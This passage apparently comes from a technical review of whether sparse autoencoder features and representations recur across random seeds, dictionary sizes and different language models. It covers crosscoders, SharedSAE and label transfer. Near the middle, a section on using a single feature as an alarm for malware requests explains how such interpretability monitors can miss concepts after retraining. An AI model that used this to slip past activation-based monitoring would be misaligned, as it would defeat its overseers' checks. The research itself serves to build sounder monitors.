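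This is the clearest demonstration that a subspace can be shared while its directions are not, but it comes from one-layer models of an unusually symmetric world. Real concepts have many more relations. "Monday" differs from "Thursday" in where it falls in the working week and in the words around it, so there may be few ways to relabel the days without making ordinary text less plausible. If Riemenschneider and Frank are right about the cause, directions should match best for common concepts with many distinctive relations, and worst for rare or interchangeable ones.

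### Using a score when moving a tool

Similarity scores are useful for choosing which layers to try first when moving a probe to a new model. A developer can compute CKA or mKNN between the probe's layer and every layer of the new model, without labels, and fit maps only for the few layers that score highest. Herbst and colleagues found that the final layers never gave the highest agreement, so matching last layer to last layer is a poor default.

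Even if a similarity score is high, the probe itself still needs to be tested, especially if its concept causes little variance. When Herbst and colleagues kept only the main directions, which together account for 40% of the variance, agreement between images and text mostly remained or rose slightly. The other 60% could differ completely between two models without lowering such a score, and a safety-relevant concept might lie in that 60%.

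A low score doesn't rule out a shared direction. Suppose we reverse the earlier example, so that the models share only the formality axis, with a standard deviation of 1, and their unrelated axes have a standard deviation of 10. CKA falls to 0.0001, but a map that matched the formality axes would still transfer the probe perfectly from one model to the other.

A small labelled test is a more direct way to answer the question. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a working probe is easy to tell from chance. The negatives should include closely related concepts, such as formal English for a French probe.

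## Does a sparse autoencoder find the same features when only the random seed changes?

A labelled test can check only the concepts someone has labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels and learn thousands of directions, so they seem well suited to comparing models feature by feature. That comparison makes sense only if SAEs reliably find the same features in a single model. Researchers can test this by training two SAEs on the same hidden states and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Both dictionaries then use the same coordinates, so a badly fitted map between them can't explain any disagreement.

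### How training works and how researchers match features

An SAE computes a list of activations $z$ from a hidden state $h$, then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and training usually keeps its length at 1. A dictionary for GPT-2 small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, might have 16,384 features. Training reduces the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ while keeping most activations at zero. The older type of SAE sets negative activations to zero (a ReLU) and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the positive ones (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE instead keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

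The seed can matter because the training error has many local minima, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers have to match them before comparing two autoencoders. The simplest rule pairs each feature with the one in the other autoencoder that has the highest cosine with it, and counts a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. This rule can give two features the same partner, which the Hungarian algorithm avoids by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice matters little in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

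A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair of features reached 0.7. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart. In the shared-plane example, the French directions of models A and B were 45 degrees apart, so they would count as the same feature.

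### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They matched features between seeds with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared 30% of their features. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, they shared 42%.

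Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the hidden states but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

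The 30% figure is near the low end of reported results. In Paulo and Belrose's comparisons, overlap falls as the dictionary grows or as $k$ rises, and increases with longer training. Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size trained with a sparsity penalty, and 94% of the features matched on decoder cosine alone.

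### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Estimating how often a feature recurs takes more than two runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. They took one run as the anchor and computed each feature's reappearance probability, the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match. They call a feature stable if that probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

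At this setting, 52.2% of features were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between. Another table in the paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares are uncertain by several percentage points. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so two runs share about three quarters of their features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE on this layer. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the hidden states that an SAE's reconstructions reproduce.

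| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of $k$) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

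The L1 type is the most stable but reconstructs hidden states less accurately. When accuracy is nearly equal (second and third rows), it is still more stable, but by a smaller margin and with almost three times as many active features.

Stability varied even more between models and layers. In Gemma-2 2B, 0.5% of features were unstable at layer 18, while in Pythia-160M, 47% were unstable at layer 7 with a dictionary of 65,536 features.

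As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features on GPT-2 fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features had little effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than offsets the difference. Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones clearly reduced it. Next-token prediction showed the same pattern when the researchers put the rebuilt hidden states back into GPT-2.

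The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. One unstable feature, for example, responded to words that start with "wr". Stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features were stable across seeds, so the stability in the trained model reflects something GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score highly, so a high-scoring description is poor evidence that a feature is real, and recurrence across seeds is a better check.

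### Do unstable features share a subspace?

A feature found with only one seed might still lie in a subspace that autoencoders trained with other seeds also find. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this shared subspace, within a single language model, explains much of why individual features change with the seed.

Their first piece of evidence is that unstable features fill fewer dimensions. They stacked the directions of these features into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ and computed its effective rank:

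$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

This measure equals the full dimension if all the singular values are equal, and is smaller if a few are much larger than the rest. For unstable features it was 0.59 to 0.65 of the full dimension, depending on the cut-off, compared with about 0.81 for equally large sets of stable features. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions for the unstable features and 620 for the stable ones.

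Next, they took the $r$ leading directions of one run's unstable features and measured how much of the squared length of another run's unstable features lay in the subspace those directions span. They report that this subspace approximates the other run's features accurately.

However, a random 450-dimensional subspace would already contain 59% of the squared length on average, by the $r/d$ rule. Any large set of SAE features probably also leans towards the directions in which hidden states vary most, so two sets from the same model could share leading directions whether or not their features are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the curves between runs only with the curves within a run, and give a random baseline only for a synthetic model. A more convincing test would use a smaller subspace, such as one with 50 dimensions, where the random baseline is 6.5%. It would also check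 whether one run's unstable subspace captures the other run's unstable features better than it captures that other run's stable features.

Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run. It worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.67 to 0.73. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. So unstable features point into a recognisable region that recurs across seeds. But the classifier is linear, so it only separates one side of the space from the other and doesn't show that the region is a low-dimensional subspace.

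### A synthetic model with a shared plane

To show that the mechanism is possible, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, while features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

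*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies to TopK SAEs a uniqueness theorem that explains why the plane is a problem. Suppose that, in each of two dictionaries, no two different combinations of at most $k$ features give the same vector. If both dictionaries rebuild the data exactly from $k$ features per point, and the data contain enough different combinations, the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their features. Twenty features in a plane break the first condition when $k$ is 2 or more, because a weighted sum of two of them can equal a third.

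The 25% reappearance rate in the synthetic experiment suggests that many of the learned features point partly out of the plane, so "same plane, different axes" doesn't fully describe the result. If a run placed just four evenly spread features in the plane, every direction in the plane would lie within 45 degrees of one of them and would pass the 0.7 threshold. With 20 features there, nearly all should match. This fits the researchers' finding that the learned subspaces are clearly more similar between seeds than a random baseline, which is a weaker result than full recovery of the plane.

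They also caution that the synthetic model doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real SAE arises this way. The dilution of curved concepts that Bhalla and colleagues describe is another possible cause.

### Are the stable matches real?

The same geometry could make some features look stable by accident, because when many features share a subspace, one of them may pass the threshold by chance. Lim and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, where 64% of features recurred in both of two other runs at $k = 64$. Over the same text, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. So matched features usually respond to the same tokens, and the loose threshold seems to produce few accidental matches in practice.

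They found that features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more room to rotate the axes. A feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82. Six such statistics from one training run gave 0.87, so a developer can estimate which features are stable without retraining many SAEs. This counts against the idea that crowding causes instability, but the correlation test covers only features that did match, so it remains open whether the unmatched ones share a subspace.

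In all of these experiments, every run saw the data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match. In practice, retraining would usually change the order as well as the seed.

### Stable features still depend on dictionary size

Even a feature that recurs with every seed may disappear when the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Other features overlapped with those already in the smaller SAE and could replace them.

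Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose the data contain three shapes in three colours. Six features, one for each shape and each colour, can describe every combination with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active at a time, so training for sparsity favours them when the dictionary is large enough. Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included "scientists", "famous people" and "German". The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

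High agreement between seeds doesn't show that features are the basic units of a model. Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between SAEs of the same size, but found no size that gave a definitive set of features.

### Ways to make features more stable

Song and colleagues think much of the instability is avoidable. They chose SAE settings by how well three runs agreed, and reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. They found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. One reason may be that Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs contained many rarely active features, which lowered their average similarity.

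*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) changes the training itself by requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real data points. This made dictionaries much more stable in image models, where ordinary TopK runs had an average matched cosine of about 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text but couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE so that its first feature is useful alone, its first two are useful together, and so on. On artificial data, the average cosine similarity with the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2 2B, the early features became more stable, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than with Matryoshka SAEs, which order features only in groups.

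In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) add a small penalty on large weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the success rate of steering with a feature rose from 6% to 13%. The penalty also left about 90% of the features dead, so Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.

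Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match, far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found stable in the same layer of the same model with a dictionary half the size. Training length could explain some of the gap. Among features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

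A third approach is to combine runs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of several runs, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 that recur most often and briefly train the resulting dictionary on 2 million tokens. The new dictionary had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary one and far fewer unstable features. This method is the most promising of these for text because it loses so little accuracy, but it requires training several SAEs first.

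### Using a single feature as an alarm

Suppose a developer finds an SAE feature that is active on requests for malware and uses it as an alarm. Seed dependence won't break the alarm while the model and the SAE stay the same, since the feature's weights are fixed. But if the developer updates the model and trains a new SAE, the feature may have no counterpart in the new SAE, and even a good match needs a new threshold and new validation.

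The developer also can't treat the absence of a malware feature from the dictionary as evidence that the model doesn't represent malware, because another seed might have produced one. A larger dictionary might have split the concept into several narrower features, and an alarm on one of them would miss the rest.

Features for rare concepts change the most between seeds. In the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. This is a problem for alarms, which often have to detect rare events. Unstable features barely affect average prediction, but they could still matter for an alarm, because a feature that matters only in rare cases hardly changes an average.

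The developer can check whether a feature recurs by training three more SAEs with different seeds, which takes little compute. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.95 has an 86% chance of recurring in all three, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a 13% chance. The developer should also confirm that the matched features are active on the same examples of malware. If they aren't, a probe trained on labelled examples is a safer choice, because its direction doesn't depend on how an SAE divided the space.

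A comparison between two models' dictionaries needs a baseline for how many features two runs on the same model share when only the seed changes. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, that figure is about 75%, so a 60% match between two models would be close to the most the method could be expected to find.

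## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in different models?

SAEs trained on different models have no coordinates in common, so researchers can't match their features by cosine similarity as they do for SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Some researchers train a separate SAE on each model and match features by the tokens on which they are active. Others train one dictionary for several models at once, so that each entry has a direction in every model. Separate SAEs show weaker agreement than a joint dictionary, partly because each one learns its own dictionary. A joint dictionary avoids that problem, but its training rewards shared features, so the method may produce some of the agreement.

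### Matching features after training

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the idea that two SAEs might learn different features but arrange them similarly. Their method needs two models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens:

1. Run the same text through both models and record every feature's activation on every token.
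2. Pair each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features have the same partner.
4. Stack the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, one pair per row, and compare the two matrices.

The last step uses two scores. One is SVCCA, computed over features instead of texts. The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), takes the distances between all features in one model and the distances between their partners in the other, then correlates the two lists. Rotating either model's space changes neither score, so the scores test relations among features, such as whether two features that are close together in model A have partners that are close together in model B.

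The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost exactly 0. RSA may be low because most SAE directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the distances between them hardly vary and small errors can change their order.

The third step has a large effect on these scores. It typically keeps about 20% of the pairs, so the 0.70 describes a selected minority of features. In a test with two SAEs on the same one-layer model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. For one pair of Pythia layers, dropping features that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. Lan and colleagues have a sensible reason for the filter. Features for names and food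 might both be active on exclamation marks, and the correlation would then pair two unrelated concepts. Still, anyone who quotes the score should also state what share of the pairs was kept.

A control experiment compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights. The similarity scores were very low, so the similarity between trained models isn't just a product of the text.

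They also compared groups of related features. For 24 pairs of emotion features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the SVCCA similarity score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs within the group. Country features scored 0.72 between the Pythia models but 0.39 between two Gemma models, where 7% of shuffles scored at least as high.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the method to more layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 and RSA at 0.22, both in the middle layers. When they merged groups of features, "nature and people" scored 0.63, but "country and people" scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that the models rarely group countries with people during training, but bad pairing would explain the low score just as well.

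Tools built on the smaller model would need a map between the two models to work on the larger one, because the models have different widths. A high SVCCA score doesn't provide that map, so it doesn't support Son and colleagues' conclusion that developers could use the tools unchanged.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) extends correlation matching to a comparison between Transformers and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. This comparison also depends on a shared tokenizer.

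In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by comparing hidden states at the points where all the tokenizers have covered the same text. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and another reads "198" and "9", they compare the hidden states after the final 9. They trained separate SAEs on four models with one to two billion parameters (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3) and found each feature's best-correlated partner in each of the other models. The median correlation was 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds reached 0.77. Matching raw hidden-state coordinates instead of features gave 0.14.

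This is the most direct evidence on the question because joint training could not have inflated it. SAEs trained on different models find related features, but these features correspond much less closely than those of two SAEs trained on the same model. However, the comparison with 0.77 is based on a single pair of seeds.

### Active on the same tokens, arranged differently

Even a perfect correlation between activations wouldn't show that one linear map carries every feature's direction to its partner's. Suppose two models each have a feature for French, one for German and one for Italian, and that each text is in one language only. In both models the three directions lie in a plane, at these angles:

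| | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0° | 60° | 120° |
| Model B | 60° | 0° | 120° |

Suppose every hidden state has length 1, and a feature is active when the state's component along the feature's direction exceeds 0.6. The hidden state for a French text has a component of 1 along the French direction and at most 0.5 along the others, so only the French feature is active. German and Italian texts likewise activate only their own features, so the activations agree perfectly between the models.

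In model A, however, the German direction is the sum of the French and Italian ones, and every linear map preserves sums. A map that sends A's French and Italian directions to their partners in B must send A's German direction to

$$(0.5,\ 0.87) + (-0.5,\ 0.87) = (0,\ 1.73),$$

which is perpendicular to B's German direction, $(1, 0)$. So no linear map matches all three.

The conflict arises because three directions in a plane can't be linearly independent. An SAE with 32,768 features for hidden states of 2,048 numbers has many such dependencies. With fewer features than dimensions, some linear map usually fits all the pairs, as it does with too few anchor texts, so we can test the map only on features left out of the fitting.

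In real models, too, features with correlated activations often differ in geometry. Lan and colleagues found sets of feature pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Son and colleagues found some of their highest activation correlations in early and late layers, where SVCCA was low. Features in early layers may respond mostly to particular words, which would make them easy to match by activation even if the two models arrange them differently.

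### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each model but only one activation per feature. For hidden states $x^A$ and $x^B$ from the same text, it computes

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^A x^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B x^B + b\right), \qquad \hat x^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B,$$

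where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are feature $i$'s directions in the two models, with lengths that training can change. The original version minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right).$$

Researchers then sort the features by relative norm, $\|d_i^A\| / (\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$. A value near 1 means the feature helps reconstruct only model A's activations, a value near 0 means it helps reconstruct only model B's, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it. Most applications compare versions of one model, such as training checkpoints in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) or a model before and after fine-tuning in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026).

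The main objection to this method is that training can produce shared features by itself. Suppose A and B each have a feature for French, and the two are active on nearly the same texts. Two separate entries for these features take up two of the $k$ places that a TopK rule allows. A merged entry takes up only one, which leaves a place for another entry that can reduce the error elsewhere. TopK therefore favors merging even when the match is imperfect. The penalty in the formula above is neutral, because a merged entry adds exactly as much to it as two separate entries with the same activation.

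*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much the sparsity rule matters. Its crosscoders were trained on pairs of hidden states from Pythia-1.4B, including pairs from two layers and pairs from two stages of training. When TopK was the sparsity rule, no feature in any pair was exclusive to one input.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) separately trained two five-layer models on the same billion tokens. One was an ordinary dense model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near 0, so the researchers concluded that the crosscoder overestimates sharing. But they don't describe fitting a map between the models' coordinates before taking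 the cosines. Without such a map, even a perfectly shared feature would normally have a cosine near 0.

Their best version designated a set of features as shared in advance and gave each one the same vector in both models. Classified by relative norm, 18,940 features were shared, 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 910 to the mixture of experts. Some of the shared features outside the designated set pointed in nearly opposite directions in the two models, with a cosine of about −1.

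The fixed features could explain a cosine of −1, which almost never occurs by chance in a space with many dimensions. Suppose French has the direction $u$ in the dense model and $v$ in the mixture of experts. A fixed feature can add the average, $(u+v)/2$, to both. A second feature that is active on the same texts can correct the error by adding $(u-v)/2$ in the dense model and $(v-u)/2$ in the other. These two vectors point in opposite directions but have equal lengths, so the second feature is classified as shared based on its relative norm. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the opposed features result from forcing one vector on two unaligned spaces and don't mean that the models represent a concept in opposite ways.

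Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B to find differences between models from different developers. They used 131,072 features and 100 million matched positions in text. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so they still helped to reconstruct Qwen's activations. The paper's own design reserves some features for each model and sets those features' vectors in the other model to zero. It explained the same share of the variance, 0.817, as the standard crosscoder.

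On artificial data with known concepts, the reserved features recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but also included more false positives. For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models' hidden states without using the crosscoder. They steered one model with a feature and the other with its mapped version, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Many features that looked exclusive to one model in the standard crosscoder had nearly identical effects in both. The reserved features more often failed to transfer.

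One reserved feature in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, but steering with it had almost no effect in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that the difference is in how the models represent the concept, since Llama also has information about the party. A feature can also fail to transfer because the fitted map is poor in the feature's part of the space. Most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

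Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the shared features causally. They took a vector that makes Llama flatter its users and found the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to it. They then combined the matching directions in Qwen, and the resulting vector made Qwen flatter its users in a similar way. This is evidence that the features match as a group, but not that each one matches individually.

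### Encoding each model on its own

Both models contribute to every activation in a crosscoder, so an activation doesn't show whether either model alone would have produced it. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this with a different training procedure. At each step they pick one model $i$ at random, encode its hidden states, and use the result to rebuild the hidden states of every model $j$:

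$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}(x^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\right), \qquad \hat x^{(j)} = D^{(j)} z, \qquad \mathcal L = \sum_j \|x^{(j)} - \hat x^{(j)}\| .$$

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE on three image models and compared its features with those of SAEs trained separately on each. Depending on the model, 23% to 38% of the universal features matched a feature in the separately trained SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also differ from seed to seed, so the result needs to be compared with the overlap between two such SAEs.

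SharedSAE adapts the idea to language models. Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which gives activations $a_m$ for 32,768 shared features. In half of the training steps, the 128 active features are

$$I = \text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right).$$

Dividing by the length stops the model with the largest hidden states from dominating the sum. In the other half, the activations of one randomly chosen model determine $I$. Each decoder then learns to rebuild its own model's hidden states from each model's activations, including those of its own model.

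Ognev and colleagues encoded each model separately when they compared the systems. SPARC, an earlier method, always selects the active features from all the models together during training.

| System | Explained variance | Median correlation of a feature's activations between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | 0.45 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.00 |
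| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.00 |

A correlation measured when models jointly determine the active features is weak evidence of what each model represents. SPARC's median correlation was 0.94 when all four models determined the active features together, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90, but it fell to 0 when each model was encoded alone. The zero exaggerates the failure, because most of SPARC's dictionary consists of rarely active features, and about 7,600 common ones still agreed well in some pairs of models.

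SharedSAE passes that test, but its training still rewards agreement. In an earlier, smaller experiment, Ognev and colleagues removed the loss term for reconstructing one model's activations from another's. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so that term doesn't account for most of the agreement. Features were still selected jointly, which may account for some of it. When one model's activations were used to reconstruct another's, the explained variance fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Correlation ignores scale, so features can be active together but at strengths the other model's decoder can't use.

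A test on a held-out model is more independent of joint training. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary without Gemma, fitted a linear map from Gemma's hidden states to Qwen's, and applied Qwen's encoder to the mapped states. The resulting activations correlated at 0.72 with those of the other models, compared with 0.45 for separate SAEs. The models may therefore contain similar information, with much of the mismatch between separate SAEs coming from how each SAE divides the space. The test isn't neutral, because joint training on three models already favours features that transfer.

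They also replaced one model's hidden states with a version decoded from another model's activations. This recovered 94% of the predictive ability that the model loses when its hidden states are replaced by their average. Decoding from the model's own activations recovered 95% to 97%.

The decoder directions agree much less than the activations do. On the features that all four models use, SVCCA was 0.34 (0.17 for shuffled pairs) and RSA was 0.31 (0 for shuffled pairs). So SharedSAE gives good evidence that one set of features can describe all four models, but weaker evidence that the models arrange those features in the same way.

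Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that they have no single measure of agreement that is independent of the shared training. One useful control would be to train a shared dictionary on a real model and a model with random weights, to see how much agreement the method creates from the text alone. Another would be to train two shared dictionaries on separate groups of models and check whether the same features appear in both.

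### Separating shared from private features

SharedSAE has no features reserved for one model, so it can't give a fair estimate of how much the models don't share. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, include both kinds of feature. They project the hidden states of several image models to a common width with fixed random matrices and pass them all through one encoder. A learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, then splits the activations $z_i$ of model $i$ between a shared dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$ and a private one $D_i^{\text{pr}}$:

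$$x_i' \approx (g \odot z_i)\, D^{\text{sh}} + \big((1-g) \odot z_i\big)\, D_i^{\text{pr}} .$$

Here $x_i'$ is the projected hidden state and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The shared and private dictionaries together explained 60% of the variance in three image models. The shared dictionary alone explained 54%, and the private ones alone explained 11%. The training loss rewards good reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone, so we can't conclude from these figures that about 90% of what the models represent is shared.

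Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with 20% for universal SAEs and 41% for SPARC, but those two figures measure how well one model's activations rebuild another model's hidden states. The gated method rebuilds each model's hidden states from that model's own activations, and a dictionary could do this well even if each model used different entries.

Zhu and Luo's retrieval test is more convincing. They took one model's shared reconstruction of an image and searched for the same image among another model's reconstructions. This worked up to a hundred times better than searching with the projected hidden states, although absolute success rates were low. They leave open whether the method would work for language models.

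### Carrying a label from one model to another

Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, so it would help if labels written for one model also applied to another. For features that stand for a clear concept, matching features between separate SAEs may be enough to transfer the labels. Ognev and colleagues took the features that best detected each of ten kinds of content in one model and tested their matched partners in another. On average, the partners kept 97% of the original features' average precision, a measure of how well they rank positive examples above negative ones. They kept 78% in the worst category, while SharedSAE kept nearly 100% in every category. The original features weren't strong detectors themselves, with average precision between 0.15 and 0.43.

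A second experiment tested written descriptions of 100 SharedSAE features. Only 17% met a strict standard of clarity in at least one model, though features of the separate SAEs met a similar standard even less often. Across all four models, the descriptions that passed had an average clarity of 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

A feature's effects were less consistent between models than the inputs that activate it. Scores for whether a description fits the feature's activations correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for whether changing the feature changes the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. A developer can therefore reuse a label as a first guess about what activates a feature, but should retest any steering effect in the new model.

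To add a new model to SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues kept the existing features and labels fixed and trained only an encoder and a decoder for that model, which took less than an hour on one GPU. The result explained 97% to 98% as much variance as a separate SAE. This training pushes the new model's encoder to activate the same features as the old ones, so it is partly responsible for any high agreement afterwards. A developer should therefore check each important label on fresh examples, using only the new model's activations.

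A fixed dictionary also has no feature for a concept that only the new model represents in a usable way. For example, a dictionary built from Llama and similar models might have no feature for Qwen's political alignment, even if it explained most of the variance in Qwen's activations. To look for new behaviour, a developer also needs features reserved for the new model or a separate SAE trained on it.

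## Can parts of one model be joined to another by a simple map?

Matching SAE features shows which concepts two models share, but not whether one model's layers can use the other's hidden states. Model stitching tests this directly. Researchers keep both models fixed and fit a simple map $T$ that converts hidden states from the first layers of model A into inputs for the later layers of model B, which finish the computation.

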